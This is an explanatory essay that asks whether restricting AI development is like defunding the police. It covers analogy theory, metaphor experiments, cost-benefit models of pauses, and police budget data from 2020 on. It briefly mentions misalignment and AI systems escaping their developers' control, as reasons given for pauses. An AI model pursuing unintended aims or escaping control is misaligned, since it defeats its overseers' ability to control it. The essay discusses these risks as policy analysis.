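# Is restricting AI development like defunding the police? When misuse of a technology is a reason to limit it

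## What does the comparison say, and who makes it?

The comparison between restricting artificial intelligence (AI) and defunding the police is an argument against limits on AI. In 2020 protesters across the United States responded to police killings by demanding cuts to police budgets. A common answer was that some officers abuse their power, but cutting the whole force would deprive the public of the protection the other officers provide. People also misuse AI, meaning that they deliberately cause harm with it, for example by making fake sexual images of women and children. Politicians give such misuse as one reason for limiting AI. According to the comparison, those politicians are making the same mistake as the protesters.

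Whether restricting AI is like defunding the police depends a good deal on what the two phrases mean. "Defund the police" had at least four meanings in 2020, and "restricting AI" can mean a city's ban on rent-setting software or a permanent ban on machines smarter than people.

### What "defund the police" asked for

In May 2020 Derek Chauvin, a Minneapolis police officer, murdered George Floyd. Protests followed in all fifty states, and "defund the police" became their slogan. In *To 'Defund' the Police*, the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin (2021) traces the idea to the "invest/divest" demand made a few years earlier by the Movement for Black Lives, which wanted to move money from police, prisons and surveillance into Black communities. Politicians of both parties rejected the slogan, but policymakers who disliked it were still proposing reforms that would reduce police funding. To clear up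 the confusion, Eaglin asked what each kind of cut was for and distinguished four positions.

The least ambitious version of defunding simply saves money. In 2020, New York City council members pledged to cut $1 billion from police spending. The budget that followed cut $350 million of overtime and delayed hiring about 1,160 officers. It also moved the $400 million cost of school safety agents to the Department of Education on paper, though the department was already paying about $300 million towards it. Eaglin interprets the result as cost-cutting with little change to policing.

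Supporters of oversight use money to influence police conduct. In June 2020 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that required departments to ban chokeholds, except where the law allows deadly force, to qualify for federal grants. Joe Biden, then a presidential candidate, refused to back defunding and in the same answer proposed making federal aid depend on "basic standards of decency and honorableness". Eaglin counts such conditions as a kind of defunding because a department that refuses them can lose money, though she notes that hardly anyone describes them that way.

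Eaglin uses "recalibration" to mean taking some jobs, and the money for them, away from the police. Her example is a 2020 proposal by Chicago alderperson Rossana Rodriguez Sanchez for 24-hour crisis teams that would answer mental health calls in place of officers. The city's public health department would run the teams with money from the police budget. In 2017 Chicago gave its police 38.6% of a $3.7 billion general fund and its Department of Family and Support Services 2.1%.

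Abolitionists, who go furthest, think that years of attempted reform have failed and that more will fail too, and they see budget cuts as a first step towards a society without police. They want to "make them obsolete", in a phrase Eaglin quotes from the activist Mariame Kaba, by building other ways of responding to harm. They do not propose to close police departments overnight.

Most people use "defunding the police" to mean cutting police budgets, usually to pay for other services, which puts it towards the middle of this range. Some advocates eventually want to abolish the police.

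The activists' reason for wanting to defund the police matters at least as much as the size of the cuts they wanted. The comparison presents them as wanting to punish a whole force for the conduct of a few officers. That presupposes a bad-apple account, in which an institution's harms come from a few members and end once someone deals with them. The activists mostly held a structural account, in which the harms come from how the institution normally works. According to Eaglin, they saw police killings as a symptom of how American government and criminal law marginalize poor Black people. Current Affairs' *We Still Need to Defund and Abolish the Police* argues more bluntly that the police "aren't here to keep you safe".

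Opponents of the demand to defund the police disagreed about what was wrong with it. Barack Obama objected to the slogan, which he thought lost a large part of its audience as soon as anyone said it. Matthew Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *Defund police is a bad idea, not a bad slogan*, objected to the policy itself. The comparison with AI holds only if Yglesias was right, because if the wording was the only fault, the policy contained no mistake that AI restrictions could repeat. Which of them was right depends largely on what happens to crime and police violence when police forces shrink.

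### What "restricting AI" can mean

AI proposals also range from mild to drastic. The mildest are use restrictions, which prohibit particular uses of a technology, no matter who built it. In *AI Regulation*, the AI Now Institute urges local governments to ban biometric technologies, algorithmic rent-fixing and the use of surveillance to set wages, and cites Jersey City, Philadelphia, Minneapolis and San Francisco as examples to follow. Such bans don't stop a company from training the most capable model it can.

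Conditions on release come next. They require a developer to pass a test or hold a licence before putting a system into service. Limits on capability are stricter because they rule out any system that can do certain things. The campaign group ControlAI wants both. A hostile account of its programme, Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind*, lists a licensing system for advanced AI, a requirement that companies show in advance that a system will not use forbidden capabilities, and a ban on capabilities such as hacking and automated AI research.

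Limits on capability are where the scale moves from use restrictions to development restrictions, which limit the building of more capable systems regardless of their intended use. A pause is also a development restriction, and it halts the training of more capable AI systems until stated conditions hold. One developer or country can pause alone (a unilateral pause), or all the leading ones can pause together (a coordinated pause). Several heads of AI companies have spoken favorably of a coordinated pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A permanent ban is at the far end of the scale, and it usually applies to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. ControlAI wants to forbid the deliberate development of superintelligence.

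How much a measure forbids is separate from how far it goes beyond the evidence of harm. The essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, grades interventions partly by whether they respond to past or expected harm, and demands a stronger justification when the harm is only expected. A ban on rent-fixing software responds to something landlords already do, while a ban on superintelligence would stop something nobody has yet released.

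The best-known American proposal is hard to place on this scale. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, the moratorium would last until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe and effective, that workers share in the economic gains, and that AI does not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24. It would prohibit both new data centers and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive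 legislation on AI, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office.

Like a pause, the moratorium would end when stated conditions were met, but it would stop only the construction of data centers. Companies could keep training more capable models in the ones they already have. For this reason, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) distinguishes the moratorium from a pause in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. He thinks voters want a pause on AI itself, and that the way to get one is to target the chips.

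Sanders, an independent, had by then moved in the same direction. Bolt (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development*, reported on August 11 that the senator wanted all AI development to stop because of worries about safety and control. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) adds that he also wants a ban on superintelligence. Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president about his call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and none embraced it (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing it when he said that a pause was fine, "but then what?"

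The comparison fits Ocasio-Cortez's proposal much better than Sanders's, because their reasons differ. When Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium, she cited sexually explicit deepfakes, immigration officers' use of AI to surveil Americans, and rising electricity bills. The first two are complaints about what particular people do with AI, so a critic could fairly answer that she wants to limit the whole technology because some people abuse it. Sanders's August call rests on the fear that people will lose control of the machines. That danger is called misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend, and it can happen even if nobody misuses AI.

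### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. The police do something valuable: they protect people from crime.
2. Some officers abuse the powers of the job.
3. Cutting the budget of the whole force reduces the protection along with the abuse.
4. Discipline, prosecution and better rules can reduce the abuse and leave the protection in place.
5. So a city should reform its police and not defund them.
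6. AI is like the police in these respects. It does a great deal of good, some people misuse it, limits on its development would cost everyone some of the good, and the law can go after the misusers directly.
7. So governments should act against misuse and leave development alone.

People dispute nearly all of this argument. *Current Affairs* rejects step 1, and if the problem is structural, "some officers" in step 2 is the wrong description. Abolitionists deny step 4. Someone who accepts every step about the police can still reject step 6, which combines four separate claims about AI.

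The data center industry makes the claim about lost benefits against the Sanders bill. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services". The claim has some merit, since demand for AI is growing and new services need data centers to run in. But a police cut takes officers off the streets this year, whereas a pause would leave existing AI systems in use and delay better ones. That delay could still be a heavy loss if the better systems would have cured diseases, but it is a different kind of loss from the one in step 3 and much harder to measure.

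Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, accepts that regulation might slow AI more than it should, but in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) she calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of regulating too little. She likens people who fear that a halted AI industry would never restart to someone on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. Her comparison works only if the danger of continuing is as obvious as the danger of being on fire, and her opponents deny that it is.

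Step 5 also allows more regulation than defenders of AI development may want. Police reform includes rules that bind every officer, good or bad, and Biden's 2020 position on oversight tied funding to such rules. The nearest equivalent for AI is a required test or licence before release. So a person who opposed defunding because they preferred Biden's approach can't use this argument to oppose conditions on release. If the comparison works, it is an argument against capability limits, pauses and bans, and step 7 should allow a good deal of regulation short of those.

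The steps above would apply to any useful service with some bad employees. A second reading of the comparison depends on the police's specific role of restraining criminals. Criminals don't reduce their activity when a city cuts its police force, so the cut gives them an advantage. In this reading, careful frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time) are the police, while reckless companies, hostile governments and criminals with AI tools are the criminals. A government that restrains the careful developers would therefore strengthen the dangerous ones.

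The two readings depend on different facts. Only the first gives a reason not to restrict a translation program, which does plenty of good but doesn't hold anyone in check. The second could apply even to a technology with no peaceful benefits, as people often say of nuclear deterrence. The first reading is also a reason against a coordinated pause, because the benefits of further development would be lost everywhere. The second mostly doesn't apply to such a pause, since binding every leading developer would be like disarming the police and the gangs at the same time. It applies properly to a unilateral pause, where its strength depends on replacement, the share of a restricted activity that others take up when the original providers stop.

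### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison has no known author. Its parts are easy to find, but no known article or essay states it in full. It may well circulate in conversation or on social media.

The comparison comes up in a late 2026 exchange between two well-known bloggers, Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Alexander had written against what he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines it, as quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), as the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop building advanced AI even if they expect their rivals to continue. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. If that fails, he wants the companies that take safety most seriously to stay ahead and use their lead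 to make AI safe.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarized this plan as the claim that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore accelerate. He rejects it because both sides in most conflicts sincerely believe they are in the right, so a rule that lets whoever feels sure of their own goodness accelerate would let everyone do so. On the second reading, every company in the race can regard itself as the police.

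Alexander replied with four analogies, reproduced in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). He votes for Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask them to drop out of a race. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil. He also thinks that no country should give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, and that honest people should not quit Twitter and leave it to bad people. None of the analogies involves the police, but all four share the second reading's structure, in which a better side would leave the field to a worse one if it withdrew.

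One of Pace's counter-examples comes close to policing. In it, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members as well. The example challenges the second reading at its weakest point. Police act under a law that someone else makes and enforces, and a private company racing to build superintelligence may have more in common with the militia.

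Dario Amodei, who heads one such company, Anthropic, has given the second reading a geopolitical form. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei also cites the benefits of AI, which the first reading is about, and his belief that developers can build it safely. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed.

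Others have made the argument in the first reading earlier and more simply. Jennifer Huddleston is a lawyer at NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In RealClearPolicy's *AI Is a Tool, Not a Villain*, she writes that "we don't outlaw hammers" just because someone might misuse one. The law forbids hitting people with them instead. She thinks existing laws on theft and discrimination already cover most of what worries people about AI. *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, from the R Street Institute, compares regulating AI for what its users do to punishing a library because a bigot borrowed its books. In July 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued more generally that regulation should be neutral between technologies and that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such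 (AEI, 2025). But *Innovation Can’t Win* would accept regulation that restricts applications and not the technology underneath them.

All of these are versions of an old Latin maxim, *abusus non tollit usum* ("abuse does not take away proper use"). They are also simpler than the police comparison. A hammer has no powers over anyone, and nobody supervises the people who buy one. The public pays and arms police officers, and can dismiss them. Anyone who compares AI to the police therefore concedes that it is powerful enough to need supervision, a concession that Huddleston's hammer comparison does not require.

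A related but different argument draws on gun control. The writer in Shooting News Weekly worries less about misuse than about a superintelligent system with badly chosen goals. The writer accepts that limits on large data centers might delay development for a while, but argues that they cannot last because computing keeps getting cheaper. Just as people already print guns at home, somebody will one day be able to do advanced AI research in a basement. The article recommends other precautions, such as keeping AI programs away from the controls of dams, power plants and weapons, and most of these are restrictions on use.

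## When is abuse by some a reason to limit the whole?

Some writers argue against limiting AI by comparing it to a hammer, a library or a police force. In each case, most people think it would be foolish to limit the whole because of abuse by some. Philosophers call this an argument by analogy, and they have worked out some ways to tell good ones from bad ones.

### What makes an analogy a good argument

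The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in some known respects, and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. Here the familiar case is the police, the unfamiliar one is AI, and the further feature is that it would be a mistake to cut back the whole because of abuses by some people.

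Counting similarities doesn't work as a way to judge such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this gives us no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Similarly, someone could list many things that police forces and AI have in common (both are powerful, expensive and controversial) without learning anything about whether to restrict either.

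In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the two cases, and vertical relations are the connections among the features within each case. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These horizontal similarities are real, but the argument depends on whether orbiting a sun or having a moon helps make a planet habitable, which is a vertical relation. Hesse required vertical relations to be causal, and she rejected any analogy in which the second case was known to lack something essential to the first.

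The encyclopedia's entry argues that Hesse's rules are too strict, partly because they would exclude analogies in mathematics, which don't involve causation. It instead supports two conditions that Paul Bartha proposed in 2010. The first, which he calls prior association, is a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the conclusion. The second, potential for generalization, is reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known critical difference that would break it.

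Judges reason like this too. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from a dead snail in the bottle. A court later extended the manufacturer's duty of care to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But another court refused to extend it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. Although a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, the courts cared about whether the victim had a chance to check for defects.

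The comparison should start with why defunding the police was a mistake, if it was one. The reasons already given (the lost protection, the option of disciplining abusers separately, and the advantage to criminals) are factual claims about policing that could be false, and each needs separate support before anyone applies it to AI. For example, if the worst danger from AI is misalignment, punishing people who misuse AI won't remove it, and the two cases have a critical difference of the kind Bartha describes.

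Even a good analogy may support its conclusion only weakly. The encyclopedia distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show it deserves investigation. I think most people on either side would have to admit that the police comparison is the weaker kind, since it rests on a single disputed case.

The comparison can also be used to argue for restricting AI. Someone who favors defunding can accept every similarity between police forces and AI companies and argue that police forces routinely do harm, that reform has failed, that cities are right to cut police budgets, and that governments should therefore cut back AI companies as well. The analogy implies only that the two cases should be judged the same way. Its users direct it against people who oppose defunding the police and want to restrict AI, but it is an equally strong objection to people who would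 defund the police and leave AI companies alone. Anyone who already treats the two cases alike can accept the analogy without changing their position.

### Whether comparisons change minds

A comparison can persuade people even if it proves little. In the best-known experiments on this, described in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. Everyone saw the same crime statistics, but half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it. Among 485 students, 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most of the remaining students proposed social reform, such as better schools.

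The gap was almost as large when the reports differed by a single word. In an online experiment with 253 Americans, 71% of the "beast" group and 54% of the "virus" group proposed enforcement. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most cited the statistics.

The effect disappeared when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word (64% and 65% of the two groups favored enforcement). It also disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report, in an experiment that asked people which aspect of the problem they would investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read after it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports later experiments in which the effect persisted when people chose from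 a list of policies.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* The original experiments had no neutral version of the report and no measure of what people thought before reading it. The researchers added a version that called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. They tested 253 Dutch people in the first experiment and 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans in the other three. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them.

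Whatever the report called crime, reading about it made people favor enforcement more. Steen and colleagues scored people from 0 to 2 by how many of their two favorite policies involved enforcement. The Dutch average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards, and the American average in the second experiment rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

The first three experiments could detect a medium-sized effect but would probably have missed a small one, so the fourth had more than a thousand participants. In that experiment, 53% of the "beast" group ranked an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of the "virus" group and 56% of the "problem" group. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that public opinion on crime had since shifted, and again found an effect in two new experiments. Metaphors may well sway people under some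 conditions, but the original gap of 18 percentage points looks too large to expect in general.

It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to the police comparison. A reader can miss the word "beast", but someone who says that restricting AI is like defunding the police is openly making an argument that the listener can dispute.

Comparisons are still common in AI policy. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reviews the metaphors and analogies used for AI and how they affect its governance. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), he sorts 55 of them into five categories by the aspect of AI they emphasize. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of his examples, which describe AI as a "critical strategic asset", a "generally enabling technology", "our creation" or an "agent". Maas thinks none of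 these is strictly right or wrong, but that policymakers should choose carefully because the choice can shape policy. *From tools to thieves* (2025) measured how the public sees AI from the metaphors people gave for it. That is evidence about existing attitudes, but it doesn't show whether hearing a new metaphor would change anyone's view of regulation.

### A simple model of restriction

We can use a simple model to weigh the reasons for and against restriction. Suppose a group carries out an activity, such as policing a city or developing AI. Let B be the total benefit of the activity, including any protection it provides. Let H be the expected harm from abuse, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If nobody intervenes, the net benefit to society is B − H.

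Now suppose that a government stops the group completely, and that others take up a share s of the activity. If s = 0 nobody replaces the original group, and if s = 1 the replacement is complete. Assume that the replacements provide the same benefit per unit of activity, but k times as much harm. They then produce a benefit of sB and a harm of skH, so society gets sB − skH. The restriction pays if this is more than society had before:

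sB − skH > B − H

Moving the harms to the left and the benefits to the right gives

H − skH > B − sB

which is the same as

H(1 − sk) > B(1 − s)

The left side is the harm that the restriction avoids, and the right side is the benefit that it loses.

If the replacements are as harmful as the original group (k = 1), then 1 − s cancels from both sides. As long as replacement is incomplete, the restriction is worthwhile whenever H is greater than B. Replacement can reverse the answer only if the newcomers are more or less harmful than the people they replace. If sk is greater than 1, the left side is negative, and the restriction increases the harm it was meant to prevent.

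The table works through some cases. All the numbers are invented, and B is 100 throughout.

| Case | H | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full restriction, ordinary abuse only, no replacement | 20 | 20 | 100 | −80 |
| The same, with an added 1% chance of losing 20,000 | 220 | 220 | 100 | 120 |
| The same risk, s = 0.6 and k = 1.5 | 220 | 22 | 40 | −18 |
| The same risk, s = 0.1 and k = 1.5 | 220 | 187 | 90 | 97 |
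| Use ban that stops 90% of the harm | 220 | 198 | 5 | 193 |
| Use ban that stops 30% of the harm | 220 | 66 | 5 | 61 |

The police comparison is strongest in the top row, where society gives up 100 in benefits to avoid 20 in harm, when it could have gone after the abusers instead. A use ban that sacrificed 5% of the benefit and stopped 90% of the ordinary abuse would have produced a net gain of 13.

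Adding a 1% chance of a loss of 20,000 raises H by 200 and makes the full restriction worthwhile, even though ordinary users behave exactly as before. Two people could therefore agree about all the deepfakes and fraud that AI has made possible and still disagree about a pause, because only one of them believes in the 1% chance of disaster.

More harmful developers can cancel the gain from a restriction by taking over the restricted activity. If others take up 60% of the activity and do 1.5 times as much harm per unit, the restriction avoids 22 of the 220 units of harm and loses 40 units of benefit. If they take up only 10%, it avoids 187 and loses 90. With these numbers, the lost benefit exceeds the avoided harm once others take up more than about 52% of the activity.

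A use ban sacrifices little, so it doesn't have to work perfectly. In the table, it does better than the full restriction with 10% replacement if it stops more than about 46% of the harm. The choice therefore depends largely on whether a ban on particular uses could prevent the disaster. A ban on making biological weapons with AI might reduce the chance that someone does so, but it would do nothing about a system that escapes its developers' control.

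Replacement can also count in favor of a restriction. Supporters of crisis teams want other services to take over much of what the police do, and expect them to do less harm. In the model, that means a high s and a k below 1. Suppose B is 100 and H is 20, as in the top row, but crisis teams and other services replace 90% of the work and do a fifth as much harm per unit. The cut then avoids 16.4 in harm and loses 10 in benefit, a net gain of 6.4. An opponent of defunding would answer that unarmed teams can't replace 90% of what the police do, or that they would provide less protection per unit. If the replacements provide only a fraction b of the original benefit per unit, the loss rises from B(1 − s) to B(1 − bs).

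The model adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it leaves out who gains and who loses. One district might receive most of the protection while another suffers most of the abuse, and people in the second could fairly object that the citywide total doesn't show this. The model also leaves out rights. A man beaten by an officer has a claim against the city even if policing prevents many burglaries elsewhere. On the other side, people who see AI restrictions as limits on free speech don't think the right to speak depends on whether B is larger than H.

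Irreversible losses are another difficulty. A guaranteed loss of 200 and a 1% chance of losing 20,000 add the same amount to H, although a society can recover from losing 200 and perhaps not from losing 20,000. A city that regrets cutting its police force can hire officers again, but nobody could reverse human extinction.

The model also leaves out what people learn during a temporary pause. Suppose that B is the benefit of one year's development, that ordinary abuse does 20 in harm a year, and that the 1% chance of disaster arises once, whenever development reaches a certain point. A year's pause with no replacement would lose 80, the year's benefit minus the harm from abuse. If safety research during that year cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.4%, the pause would reduce expected harm by 120 and be worthwhile, even if development then continued permanently. If the researchers learned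 nothing, the pause would lose 80 with no gain in safety.

### Two published calculations

Economists and philosophers have made more careful versions of this calculation for the largest risks. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer for every year it runs but might kill everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1% annual risk of extinction is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should run the AI. At 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

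At a 1% annual risk, people should still stop eventually, because as they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In Jones's model, they stop when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If it is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

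In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble and calculates the highest risk worth taking. With a coefficient of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in exchange for 10% annual growth. Unlimited wealth raises the limit only to 7.1%, because there is a ceiling on how much money can improve their lives. The limit rises much further, to 29%, if AI delivers the same 10% growth and also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

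Even if a risk is tolerable, it can be worth spending money to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

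The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts far higher risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

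(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33%, which is close to Jones's figure for a doubled life expectancy.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the danger. Waiting costs lives, since about 2.5% of people die each year in his model, but it makes the eventual launch safer. The best waiting time is

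t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. Suppose that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The formula then gives no wait for an initial risk of 5%, about eight months for 20%, and about nine years for 50%. In the last two cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

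These waits are short for such large risks, but they still include pauses. Bostrom thinks a pause would achieve most after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Waiting can also be worthwhile in Jones's model if safety improves with time. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

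Bostrom defends his approach by comparing building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, because everyone alive will die anyway without treatment. Other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The surgery analogy meets Bartha's test in one respect, since the danger of doing nothing makes surgery reasonable. But a patient normally consents to an operation, and one reader objected in a reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that Bostrom leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide. People may want their children to live happily, or the world not to end, as well as more years for themselves. Other readers asked why he gave so little weight to medical research as another route to longer lives, and to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude.

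Bostrom answered that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he doesn't claim is the whole truth. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer for superintelligence. His results therefore give little support to a general case against pausing, and he says they don't imply any particular policy.

In their calculations, Jones and Bostrom assume that everyone obeys a single decision-maker, so s is zero. Bostrom drops this assumption when he discusses how a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security might move it into the military. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause alone and use its lead for safety work, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at no more than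 a few months.

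## What happened when police forces were cut, enlarged or replaced?

People who compare restricting AI to defunding the police assume that defunding was a mistake. The obvious test would be to study a city that made a deep cut, kept it for several years, and recorded crime and police violence. No large American city seems to have done this after 2020, so most of the useful evidence comes from cities that hired more officers or sent other responders to certain calls.

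### How much cities cut

*U.S. Rep. Jim Jordan's list of cities that 'defunded' police* (Reyes, 2023) found that at least 14 of the 21 cities on the list shrank their proposed cuts before passing a budget or reversed course the following year. New York's proposed cut fell from $1 billion to $317 million. The list came from Jordan's staff, and the proposed cuts on it totaled $1.71 billion. Jordan, an Ohio Republican, had said in January 2023 that 20 jurisdictions had defunded their police by more than $1 billion in total.

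Most police budgets grew between 2019 and 2022. ABC7 News reported an analysis of 109 city and county budgets, of which 91 rose by at least 2% and only eight fell by more than 2%. These figures don't appear to be adjusted for inflation, and American consumer prices rose by about 14% over the same period. Only 49 of the budgets rose by more than 10%, so more than half of the departments could probably afford less in 2022 than in 2019. When reporters pointed out that his budget had gone up by $259 million, Alex Villanueva, then the sheriff of Los Angeles County, said it was "direct defunding" if his costs grew faster than his budget. But the protesters had asked for police money to be moved to other services, and inflation didn't do that.

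Levine's *BLM protests and backlash* summarizes a 2024 study of 264 cities by Mathis Ebbinghaus, Nathan Bailey and Jacob Rubel, who found no significant change in police funding from 2019 to 2021. In cities with more Republican voters, larger protests were associated with budget increases. Researchers writing for Good Authority compared the largest city in each state and found that spending fell after protests in some cities and rose in many others.

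Most of Austin's apparent cut to police spending was money for the same work, budgeted under another heading. Police spending dropped from $432 million in 2019–20 to about $306 million the next year, according to Community Impact (2021). But about $80 million was for civilian functions, such as forensics and victim services, that the council planned to move to other departments (The Texas Tribune, 2020). Another $50 million or so went into a "Reimagine Safety Fund". The council immediately moved only about $31 million, or 7% of the budget, to other public services, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ larger cities would face financial penalties for cutting police budgets* (2021). Most of this came from cutting 150 vacant officer posts, delaying four recruit classes and trimming overtime. The money paid for mental health responders, violence prevention and services for homeless people,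 among other things, according to The Austin Chronicle.

Austin's cut lasted a year. Texas passed a law to penalize large cities that reduced their police budgets, and in August 2021 Austin's council approved a record police budget of $443 million. The department still had fewer than 1,650 officers for 1,809 posts. It had gone more than a year without training recruits, and officers were leaving quickly.

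Republicans blamed the cut for rising crime in Austin. But according to the city's police officials, homicides had started to rise before anyone discussed the budget, and crime also rose in Fort Worth, which had increased its police spending. Gregorio Casar, a council member who wanted Austin to lead other cities in cutting police budgets, admitted in Axios' *"Defund the Police" lives on as a local movement* (2021) that few cities had responded meaningfully to the protests.

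Other cities stopped well short of their original promises. Members of Seattle's council set out to halve the police budget but cut it by about 11%, from $406 million to $360 million, according to The Real News Network. In November 2021, Minneapolis voted on whether to replace its police department with a Department of Public Safety, which "could include" police officers "if necessary", according to the City of Minneapolis' *2021 Ballot Questions* (2021). The measure would also have removed a rule in the city charter that tied the size of the force to the city's population, as MPR News' *Minneapolis voters reject plan to overhaul city policing* (2021) explains. It needed 51% of the vote and got 44%. A yes vote wouldn't have cut anything by itself, because the mayor and council would still have had to decide how many officers to keep.

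*Current Affairs*, which advocates abolishing the police, concludes that defunding "never happened". That is a slight exaggeration, but the cuts were mostly small, brief or never made, so it's hard to blame them for a nationwide rise in homicides. For the same reason, those years aren't evidence that a city is safe with far fewer police.

Some opponents argue that the slogan "defund the police" harmed police forces even without budget cuts. Patrick Lynch, the head of New York's largest police union, thought the movement's message had hurt the police more than any budget decision. Retirements from the city's force rose by 72% in 2020. *Civilianized safety practitioners reduce crime and disorder* (Stuart, Moore and Janulis, 2026) cites estimates that Austin, Denver and Seattle lost between 7.5% and 16% more of their officers than expected. The slogan may have driven some officers out, but so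 may the pandemic or a summer of violent clashes with protesters.

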